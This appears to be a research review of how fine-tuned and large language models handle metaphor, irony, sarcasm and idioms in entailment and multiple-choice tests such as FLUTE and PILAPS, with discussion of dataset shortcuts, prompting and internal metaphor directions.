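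For metaphors, FLUTE aimed for sentences that contradict the metaphor itself. IMPLI had paired "He absorbed the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe" with a sentence about absorbing the tribe's beverages, which doesn't contradict the metaphor because it is about something else. In FLUTE's contradicting sentence, he "utterly decimated" those beliefs. For idioms, GPT-3 received the dictionary meaning along with the phrase.

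GPT-3 also drafted the explanations. Three experts checked them all and edited between 10% (idioms) and 40% (metaphors).

The sarcastic sentences are labeled like the 2021 irony pairs. Each is marked as a contradiction of the literal premise, so a model that reads it literally still gets the right label. The entailed pairs in that part of the dataset are plain paraphrases.

### Training T5 on literal or figurative pairs

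Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the three-billion-parameter version of T5, a language model. They trained each copy to label whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, then write an explanation.

One copy trained on 366,603 pairs from *e-SNLI* (2018), which adds human-written explanations to SNLI, and the other trained on 7,035 pairs from FLUTE. The test set had 1,500 FLUTE pairs, 750 from the sarcasm part and 250 of each other type. In the table, "label and explanation" is the percentage of pairs with the right label and an explanation that scored at least 60 out of 100 on an automatic measure. The human rating also runs from 0 to 100.

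| Type | Label accuracy, e-SNLI | Label accuracy, FLUTE | Label and explanation, e-SNLI | Label and explanation, FLUTE | Human rating, e-SNLI | Human rating, FLUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 60.6 | 91.6 | 2.4 | 56.2 | 34.2 | 85.3 |
| Similes | 61.2 | 62.8 | 3.6 | 30.4 | 43.6 | 84.9 |
| Metaphors | 81.8 | 73.3 | 11.6 | 23.7 | 55.3 | 80.2 |
| Idioms | 84.8 | 79.2 | 7.6 | 66.8 | 60.9 | 83.1 |

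Training on FLUTE improved the explanations for all four types, but it raised label accuracy substantially only for sarcasm. On sarcasm, the e-SNLI model had done worse than always answering "contradiction", which would get about two thirds of the pairs right. The gain on similes was four pairs out of 250. Accuracy fell by 8.5 points on metaphors and 5.6 on idioms, although sampling error could explain the drop on idioms.

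The training settings may be to blame for these results, which otherwise suggest that models need more than figurative examples. Chakrabarty and colleagues reported a batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each weight update) of 1,024. If that figure counts pairs, the model updated its weights only about 70 times in ten passes through FLUTE, compared with about 360 times for the e-SNLI model.

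When trained to give only the label, without an explanation, the FLUTE model was right on 90.5% of the test pairs and the e-SNLI model on 74.5%.

### What the explanation scores measure

The automatic explanation score measures how closely a model's explanation resembles the one the experts approved. It averages two measures, BERTScore and BLEURT. BERTScore uses a language model's vectors to match each word in one text with the most similar word in the other. BLEURT is a language model trained to imitate human judgements of how close two texts are in meaning.

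Explanations help detect shortcuts because a label is much easier to guess than a reason. With two labels, a model that guesses is right half the time, and one that relies on a cheerful tone may do much better, but neither is likely to produce the right reason.

"The gesture was awkward" contradicts "The gesture was like a ballet move" because ballet is graceful. The e-SNLI model's explanation was "A gesture is not a ballet move." That would be equally true of an elegant gesture, which the simile describes accurately. A model that gives this explanation may be reacting to the difference between the two sentences without interpreting the simile.

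However, the FLUTE model had trained on explanations in the same style as the reference ones, which would raise its score even if its reasons were no better. Human ratings partly address this problem. Crowd workers judged whether the explanations justified the labels for 200 pairs and rated the FLUTE model's explanations 22 to 51 points higher, depending on the type of figurative language, though they agreed with one another only moderately.

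Models can also give poor explanations for literal sentences. *e-SNLI* tested an older, weaker model, trained on SNLI explanations, on MNLI, which is mostly literal. Among the first 100 test pairs, only 1.92% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct, or one in 52. Some of T5's difficulty explaining FLUTE pairs may likewise come from the move to unfamiliar sentences.

A good explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its label that way. In *Effective Cross-Task Transfer Learning for Explainable Natural Language Inference with T5*, Bigoulaeva, Sachdeva and colleagues (2022) think it very unlikely that such explanations faithfully describe the process. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested how useful the explanations were by giving them to a second model along with each sentence pair. The experts' explanations raised its accuracy from 90.5% to 95.6%, but those written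 by the FLUTE-trained T5 lowered it to 89.3%.

### The 2022 shared task

*A Report on the FigLang 2022 Shared Task on Understanding Figurative Language* (Saakyan, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that the same researchers ran on FLUTE later in 2022. They ranked entries by the percentage of pairs with a correct label and an explanation score of at least 60, and used their own FLUTE-trained T5 as the baseline. Two teams tied for first place, and the smaller T5 in *SBU Figures It Out* (Bastan and Lal, 2022) also beat the baseline.

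| System | Label accuracy (%) | Label and explanation (%) | Human rating of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 94.7 | 63.3 | 75.0 |
| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | 92.5 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Team "vund" | 93.6 | 60.7 | 71.8 |
| Bastan and Lal | 84.7 | 51.7 | 73.7 |
| Baseline | 81.7 | 48.3 | 74.4 |

These label accuracies come from the competition's leaderboard. Bastan and Lal report 88.9% for their system in their paper. Gu and colleagues report 76.7% for the baseline, which is the unweighted average of its accuracies on the four types. Counting every pair equally gives 81.7%, which is the better figure to compare with the other systems.

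The most informative result is that T5 reached 94.7% when Gu and colleagues fine-tuned it on FLUTE's pairs without DREAM's elaborations. The baseline was the same size and was trained on the same dataset. Saakyan and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to hyperparameters, the settings that control training. Gu and colleagues updated the weights after every two pairs, about 9,000 times in all.

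The better training run shows that figurative examples helped with more than sarcasm. Its score of 94.7% means about 80 mistakes in 1,500 pairs. Even if none of those mistakes were on sarcasm, the model would have been right on 89% of the similes, metaphors and idioms combined, compared with 76% for the e-SNLI model.

Training settings can affect scores as much as the training data does. Bastan and Lal trained the same model on the same pairs using 18 arrangements of the input and output, and label accuracy ranged from 71.1% to 89.9%. Much of an apparent lack of figurative knowledge in a single result could come from such choices.

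Human raters saw smaller differences between the systems than the automatic scores showed. They rated explanations for 150 pairs that every system had labelled correctly, and the baseline came third of five, close behind the two winners. The better systems improved on the baseline mostly by getting more labels right and writing explanations closer to the reference ones.

### Clues in the FLUTE pairs

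A model could score high on FLUTE by learning quirks of the dataset, so two teams trained models on the hypothesis alone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' model scored 65.5%, against 92.2% with both sentences, and Bastan and Lal's scored 67.2%, against 89.9%. Bastan and Lal concluded that the hypothesis alone is enough for most of the performance. But always answering "contradiction" would already score about 57%, and the hypothesis alone provided only about a quarter to a third of the improvement over that baseline achieved with both sentences.

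Most of that improvement must have come from the sarcasm examples. In the other three types, the same figurative hypothesis generally appears twice, once with a premise that entails it and once with one that contradicts it. A model given only the hypothesis can't score much above 50% on those. To score 65% to 67% overall, it must have correctly labeled roughly 85% to 90% of the sarcasm examples.

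FLUTE-trained T5's 91.6% on sarcasm, a 31-point rise, is therefore much less impressive than it looks. Some of this success may still reflect a real skill, because many sarcastic hypotheses contain both the cheerful remark and the unpleasant situation. If a hypothesis says how pleasant it is to hear the neighbours argue, a model can notice the clash without the premise.

### New idioms in FLUTE and in IMPLI

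Phelps, Pickard and colleagues (2024) note in *Sign of the Times* that none of the 69 idioms in FLUTE's test set appears among the 479 in its training set. Yet the system of Bigoulaeva and colleagues had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 0.952 on the test idioms, compared with 0.791 for the baseline.

The success on FLUTE and the failure on IMPLI are compatible because the datasets use different kinds of non-entailed hypotheses. FLUTE's contradictions express the opposite of the idiom's meaning, much like IMPLI's antonym swaps. Even without idiom training, RoBERTa-large handled those swaps far better than IMPLI's invented definitions.

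A model can score highly on FLUTE's idioms without being fine-tuned on FLUTE. Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 that Google further trained to follow instructions on many tasks, scored 0.956 this way. It has about three billion parameters, the same as the baseline. Its lead over the best fine-tuned system is about one of the 250 test pairs. FLUTE was public by then, and Phelps and colleagues could not rule out that some of the models they tested had been trained on it.

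### From one kind of figure to another

If training on figurative language builds a general skill, practice with one kind of figure should help with others. Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested this by training a small T5 on IMPLI before FLUTE. Accuracy on idioms in their development data rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, while accuracy on metaphors and on similes rose by less than two points each. The percentages are consistent with about 160 idiom pairs, 61 metaphor pairs and 130 simile pairs, which would mean the model gained nine idioms, one metaphor and two similes.

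They took the improvement as evidence that figurative knowledge transfers. On the official test, however, a larger T5 scored 93.27% when trained on FLUTE alone and 93.20% when trained on IMPLI before FLUTE. The small model's gain on idioms could also come from learning particular phrases, since IMPLI includes correct definitions for 697 idioms, some of which may appear in FLUTE.

Training can help with idioms in tasks other than entailment. *IdioLink* (2026) reports that fine-tuning consistently improves models that search for sentences with the same meaning, whether the wording is idiomatic or literal.

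*Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tests transfer more directly by fine-tuning several language models on Arabic poetry and then measuring how well they interpret idioms and proverbs. Accuracy on idioms rose by 2.33% across all the models. The paper suggests that training on poetry builds a sensitivity to non-literal meaning that carries over to other figures of speech.

There is little evidence for a general skill with figurative language. Fine-tuning on poetry improved LLaMA and Qwen but made ALLaM worse. Fine-tuning on material about Arab culture also raised idiom accuracy, by 1.00%, so some of the benefit of poetry training may come from extra practice with Arabic or from facts about the culture.

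## Do large language models make the same mistakes?

Fine-tuning adds some thousands of figurative examples to an existing model. Large language models such as Gemini and Llama allow a broader comparison because they were trained on far more text than RoBERTa, have many times as many parameters, and did not learn to judge sentences mainly from SNLI and MNLI. If a mistake disappears in these models, its likely causes are too little text, too small a network, or patterns learned from the standard datasets. If it remains, the cause is probably something else, such as the way the tests are built.

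The comparison can't separate the first three causes, because large models differ from RoBERTa in all three respects at once. The task usually differs too, since most tests of large models are multiple choice, a format that by itself raised RoBERTa's score on Fig-QA. The closest to a like-for-like comparison uses the 2021 metaphor pairs, on which Qwen2.5-72B made about 28 mistakes in Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri's experiment and RoBERTa had made 73. Even there, Qwen had two worked examples in its prompt and may have seen the pairs in training.

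### Eight models on metaphor and irony

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice questions about implied meaning, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. Each language has three sets:

- **Written scenarios.** These 165 questions come from PragMega, an earlier collection, and include 20 metaphors and 25 ironic remarks. In one, Mary tells her husband, "Our kids are pieces of taffy." The right answer is that the children always stick together, and the wrong ones include that they are sweet candy.
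- **Short exchanges.** In 718 questions, somebody gives an indirect reply to a question, such as "I'm more of a night owl" to "Are you a morning person?" The model decides whether the reply means yes or no.
- **Television dialogue.** These 60 questions use scenes from *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese, with 20 each on irony, humour and remarks that break one of Grice's conversational rules. There are no metaphor questions in this set.

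The table gives the English results for metaphor and irony, in percent. Guessing would score 20% on metaphor and 25% on irony. Cao and colleagues asked each question with three wordings of the prompt and averaged the scores.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Metaphor, scenarios | Irony, scenarios | Irony, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 45.00 | 50.67 | 35.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 65.00 | 53.33 | 35.00 |
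| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 78.33 | 65.33 | 48.33 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 66.67 | 49.33 | 40.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 76.67 | 52.00 | 46.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 85.00 | 77.33 | 50.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 90.00 | 80.00 | 85.00 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Undisclosed | 98.33 | 97.33 | 95.00 |
| Average of the eight | | 75.62 | 65.67 | 54.38 |
| Native speakers | | Not tested | Not tested | 85.00 |

Gemini scored 98.33% on metaphor, or one wrong answer in 60. Its scores on simple metaphors and irony show no sign of the inherent limit that Stowe and colleagues inferred from RoBERTa's trouble with idioms. The scores may slightly overstate Gemini's ability, because PragMega has been public since at least 2023 and could have been in its training data.

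### How much size matters

Within the Llama and Qwen families, the larger models nearly always did better. The set has only 20 metaphors, so each one is worth five points, but the order is the same in both families. Cao and colleagues also tried four newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which fit the pattern. They scored between 48% and 65% on the English metaphors and between 45% and 51% on the irony in the scenarios.

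Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) also tested models in *The Geometry of Metaphor*. They shortened comparisons from Fig-QA to the form "The politician is a wall", showed the models four worked examples, and asked whether a paraphrase was apt or inapt. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Family | Smaller model | Accuracy (%) | Larger model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 72.7 | 70B | 86.2 |
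| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 69.6 | 72B | 81.5 |
| Mistral | 7B | 76.5 | Mixtral 8×7B | 79.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 84.5 | 27B | 85.8 |

The gains range from about 1 point to 13.5, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Size clearly helps, but training also matters, and their effects are hard to separate. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, point out that the developers of Qwen3 trained the models up to 14B partly by having them imitate larger ones, while the 32B model was trained more fully. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B therefore also compares two training methods.

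Results on the Chinese half of PILAPS suggest that the language of the training text matters too. Averaged over all the tasks, the four models from Chinese developers scored 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese, while the other four scored 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese. On the metaphors, Qwen3-4B scored 66.67% in English and 88.33% in Chinese, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 45.00% in English and 33.33% in Chinese.

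Cao and colleagues adapted the metaphors to Chinese instead of translating them word for word, and instructed the language models that drafted the adaptations to follow natural Chinese conventions. This may have turned some novel English metaphors into familiar Chinese ones, but that would have made the questions easier for Llama too, and Llama did worse. A better explanation is that the models were trained on different amounts of Chinese text, which fits the view that models need exposure to a language and its associations before they can interpret a metaphor.

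### Irony in dialogue

Average accuracy on English irony was 11 points lower on the television dialogue than on the written scenarios, though DeepSeek did slightly better on the dialogue. But when irony, humour and rule-breaking remarks are averaged together, all eight models did worse on the dialogue in both languages.

In one scene, a man with a stiff neck is asked whether he has considered massage, and he says he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing oil on him. The right answer is that he finds the idea very unappealing, and the literal one is that he is keen to go. Cao and colleagues condensed the scenes and changed the characters' names to make models less likely to recognise the programme.

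Ten native speakers of each language also answered the dialogue questions. The English speakers scored 85% on irony, 79% on rule-breaking remarks and only 66% on humour, so the questions aren't easy for people either. Gemini beat them on all three. On irony, DeepSeek tied with them and the other six models scored between 35% and 50%. The speakers weren't tested on the scenarios, so it is unclear how much of the models' 11-point fall would also appear in people's scores.

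Cao and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type, and literal readings were the most common. In the English scenarios, they made up 94% of the errors on irony and 88% of those on metaphor. Random guessing would produce far lower shares, because the published examples have one literal reading among the three wrong answers to an irony question and two among the four wrong answers to a metaphor question.

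The dialogue results are different. Multiplying the error rates by the literal shares gives the literal answers as a percentage of all answers to the English irony questions:

| Who answered | Material | Literal answers (%) | Other wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | Scenarios | 32 | 2 |
| Eight models | Dialogue | 25 | 21 |
| Native speakers | Dialogue | 6.5 | 8 |

The models gave fewer literal answers in dialogue than in the scenarios, but their accuracy fell because they more often chose other wrong answers, usually ones that repeated something from the scene without answering the question. The longer context seems to have made these errors more likely. The models still read irony literally about four times as often as people did, and the difference was larger in Chinese, at 36% against 1.5%.

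It is less certain why literal options attract models. Cao and colleagues suggest that models choose them because they overlap with the speaker's words, which would be similar to the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in BERT. But a model that interprets the speaker literally would choose the same options, and the test cannot distinguish these explanations because it has no literal options with low overlap.

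### Telling the model to look for another meaning

If large models can work out what speakers mean but often don't do so unprompted, a hint in the prompt should help. Cao and colleagues asked models for the answer alone, for step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain-of-thought prompting), or for what the people involved were thinking or intending before the answer (theory-of-mind prompting). The table pools all eight models and leaves out the yes/no questions, because their wrong answers have no type.

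| Material | Accuracy (%): answer only | Step by step | Speaker's mind | Literal share of errors (%): answer only | Step by step | Speaker's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English scenarios | 73.48 | 74.64 | 76.22 | 78.92 | 80.43 | 73.05 |
| Chinese scenarios | 68.76 | 68.39 | 70.72 | 65.95 | 66.97 | 60.35 |
| English dialogue | 49.58 | 48.26 | 52.85 | 52.35 | 54.74 | 50.70 |
| Chinese dialogue | 47.85 | 49.44 | 53.75 | 47.02 | 50.94 | 46.22 |

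Asking about the speaker's mind raised accuracy in every row and lowered the literal share, but only by a few points. Plain step-by-step reasoning raised the literal share each time. According to *The Register Gap* (2026), an earlier study, SarcasmBench, also found that step-by-step prompting could make models worse at detecting sarcasm, and that GPT-4 did worse on the task than smaller, specially trained models.

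A stronger hint produced larger gains. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, the prompt contained a summary of Grice's theory. Another version summarised relevance theory, a rival account in which listeners look for the interpretation that gives them the most for the least effort. The questions again came from PragMega. These are the accuracies on irony and metaphor, in percent:

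| Model | Irony: answer only | Irony: step by step | Irony: Grice | Metaphor: answer only | Metaphor: step by step | Metaphor: Grice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 86 | 92 | 88 | 90 | 96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55 | 66 | 73 | 81 | 79 | 83 |
| phi-4 | 74 | 67 | 90 | 79 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64 | 56 | 72 | 69 | 70 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 44 | 55 | 55 | 66 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 51 | 70 | 59 | 62 | 62 |

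Compared with the better of the two ordinary prompts, the Gricean summary added about 11 points on irony and between 2 and 3 on metaphor. Relevance theory added about 7 points on irony and 1 on metaphor. Across all question types, phi-4 gained the most, rising from 78.1% to 87.7%.

The difference between irony and metaphor makes sense. A reader who suspects that a remark is insincere can usually take it to mean roughly the opposite of what it says, but a reader who suspects a metaphor still has to work out which property of taffy the speaker had in mind. These models may therefore have had much of the ability that irony requires without using it, whereas their mistakes on metaphor depended more on what they knew.

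The researchers tested whether any learned-sounding prompt would do as well. When told to think in line with X-bar theory, which concerns the structure of phrases, GPT-4o scored 81.2% over all the questions, compared with 87.7% using ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 94.0% using the Gricean summary. The researchers also invented a "Distance-Primacy" theory, which holds that anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. No control prompt matched the better of the two full summaries for any model. But when the prompt gave only a theory's name, GPT-4o scored 90.0% with the invented theory and 90.2% with Grice's, so Grice's name gave almost no advantage over the invented one.

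The lack of a control matters more. The researchers kept only question types where the right answer goes beyond the literal meaning, so nudging a model away from literal readings could only help. A fair test would include sincere remarks, where a model that looks for hidden meanings everywhere would lose points. This is a real risk, since GPT-5.2 tends to read literal uses of idioms figuratively.

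The gains are also less certain than the size of the test suggests. Its 100 metaphor problems and 125 irony problems are probably just 20 metaphors and 25 ironic remarks, each appearing five times with the answers in different orders, since Cao and colleagues took exactly 20 and 25 from the same collection.

### Longer reasoning

Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the built-in reasoning of the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models so that it wouldn't interfere with their prompts. Many people use these models with reasoning on, and Kou and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by giving the same model the same questions in both modes.

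Reasoning improved accuracy on Fig-QA, a test of figurative language, at every size of Qwen3 from 4B to 32B, with a gain of 10.7 points for the 8B model. The Qwen scores in PILAPS may therefore understate how well the models can interpret metaphors. Fig-QA can't show whether reasoning makes a model more likely to read figurative language literally, though, because both answer choices are figurative readings, with opposite meanings.

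Reasoning made most models interpret "some" more literally. Kou and colleagues told a model that a speaker had said "Some teenagers criticize Guy" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all teenagers criticize Guy. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B answered yes 28 points less often, and Qwen3-32B 51 points less often. Of 40 open models, 30 became more literal about "some", "or" or both.

To see when this happened, they cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at various points and made it answer immediately. It accepted the implied meaning 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after its full reasoning. The model leaned towards the implied meaning at first but later rejected it, usually after checking what the word strictly guarantees. Nobody has shown that the same happens with irony, but it would explain the higher share of literal readings under Cao and colleagues'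 step-by-step prompt.

### Metaphor inside the models

A right answer doesn't show how a model reached it, so Li and colleagues examined the vectors inside seven open models. They ran a model on "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", copied single vectors from one run into the other, and measured how much the model's answer to "literal or metaphoric?" changed. The vectors at the words that differed and at the sentence's full stop strongly influenced the answer.

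They then averaged the vectors for metaphorical sentences and for literal ones. If these averages are μ_met and μ_lit, the difference between them gives a direction, and a researcher can push a vector h along it:

h + α(μ_met − μ_lit)

where α sets the strength of the push. On sentences that a model had labelled wrongly, pushing towards the right label corrected between 54% and 88% of the answers, depending on the model. The same push changed the meanings that models wrote. Asked to explain "icy" in a sentence about icy pavement, Llama-3.1-8B normally wrote "extremely cold and slippery", and after the push it wrote "extremely cold and unfriendly".

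The direction could have tracked something simpler than metaphor. It might only separate abstract things, such as wit, from concrete ones, such as skin. In the sentences with nouns, such as "The breeze is ice" and "The breeze is cold", it might only separate sentences that end in a noun from those that end in an adjective. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a direction learned from one kind of sentence also worked on the other, where the same simple clue is absent, so it probably does reflect metaphor to some extent.

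These results make it unlikely that large models fail on metaphors because they can't recognize them. A model that recognizes a metaphor must still work out what it means. "Unfriendly" is an established sense of "icy", so the push may only have selected a meaning the model already had for the word. Li and colleagues used short English sentences built from templates and did not examine RoBERTa or any closed model.

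Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing*, argue that large models rely heavily on stored associations. They asked seven models for 20 substitutes for a metaphorical word, once with its sentence and once without, and the two lists tended to share words. The researchers think this reliance could help models with conventional metaphors but mislead them about novel ones.

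The test is lenient, because two lists get the highest score if they have one word in common. Many of the metaphors are also barely figurative. One is "appealed" in "The council appealed by case stated", for which anybody might suggest "petitioned" without seeing the sentence. However, *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Ichien and colleagues in which judges preferred GPT-4's interpretations of novel literary metaphors to those of college students, although GPT-4's fluent prose may have influenced the judges.

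### Back to entailment

Kou and colleagues also put their "some" questions in the three-way format of an entailment test, asking whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 chose the implied meaning at most 9% of the time on the logical words in the study. The larger BERT that Jeretič and colleagues trained on MNLI chose it 55% of the time on pairs with "some" and "all".

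By the loose definition of textual entailment, the newer models did worse than BERT. But the prompt asked what "must be true", and their answers were correct by that stricter standard. A score on implied meanings can therefore fall as models get better at following instructions, and a comparison between old and new models is fair only if both use the same definition of entailment.

None of these studies included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of late 2026. As of early December, no other published study appears to have tested any of them on figurative language or textual entailment. Gemini-3.5-Flash's results in PILAPS are the closest guide to how they would do on metaphor and irony.
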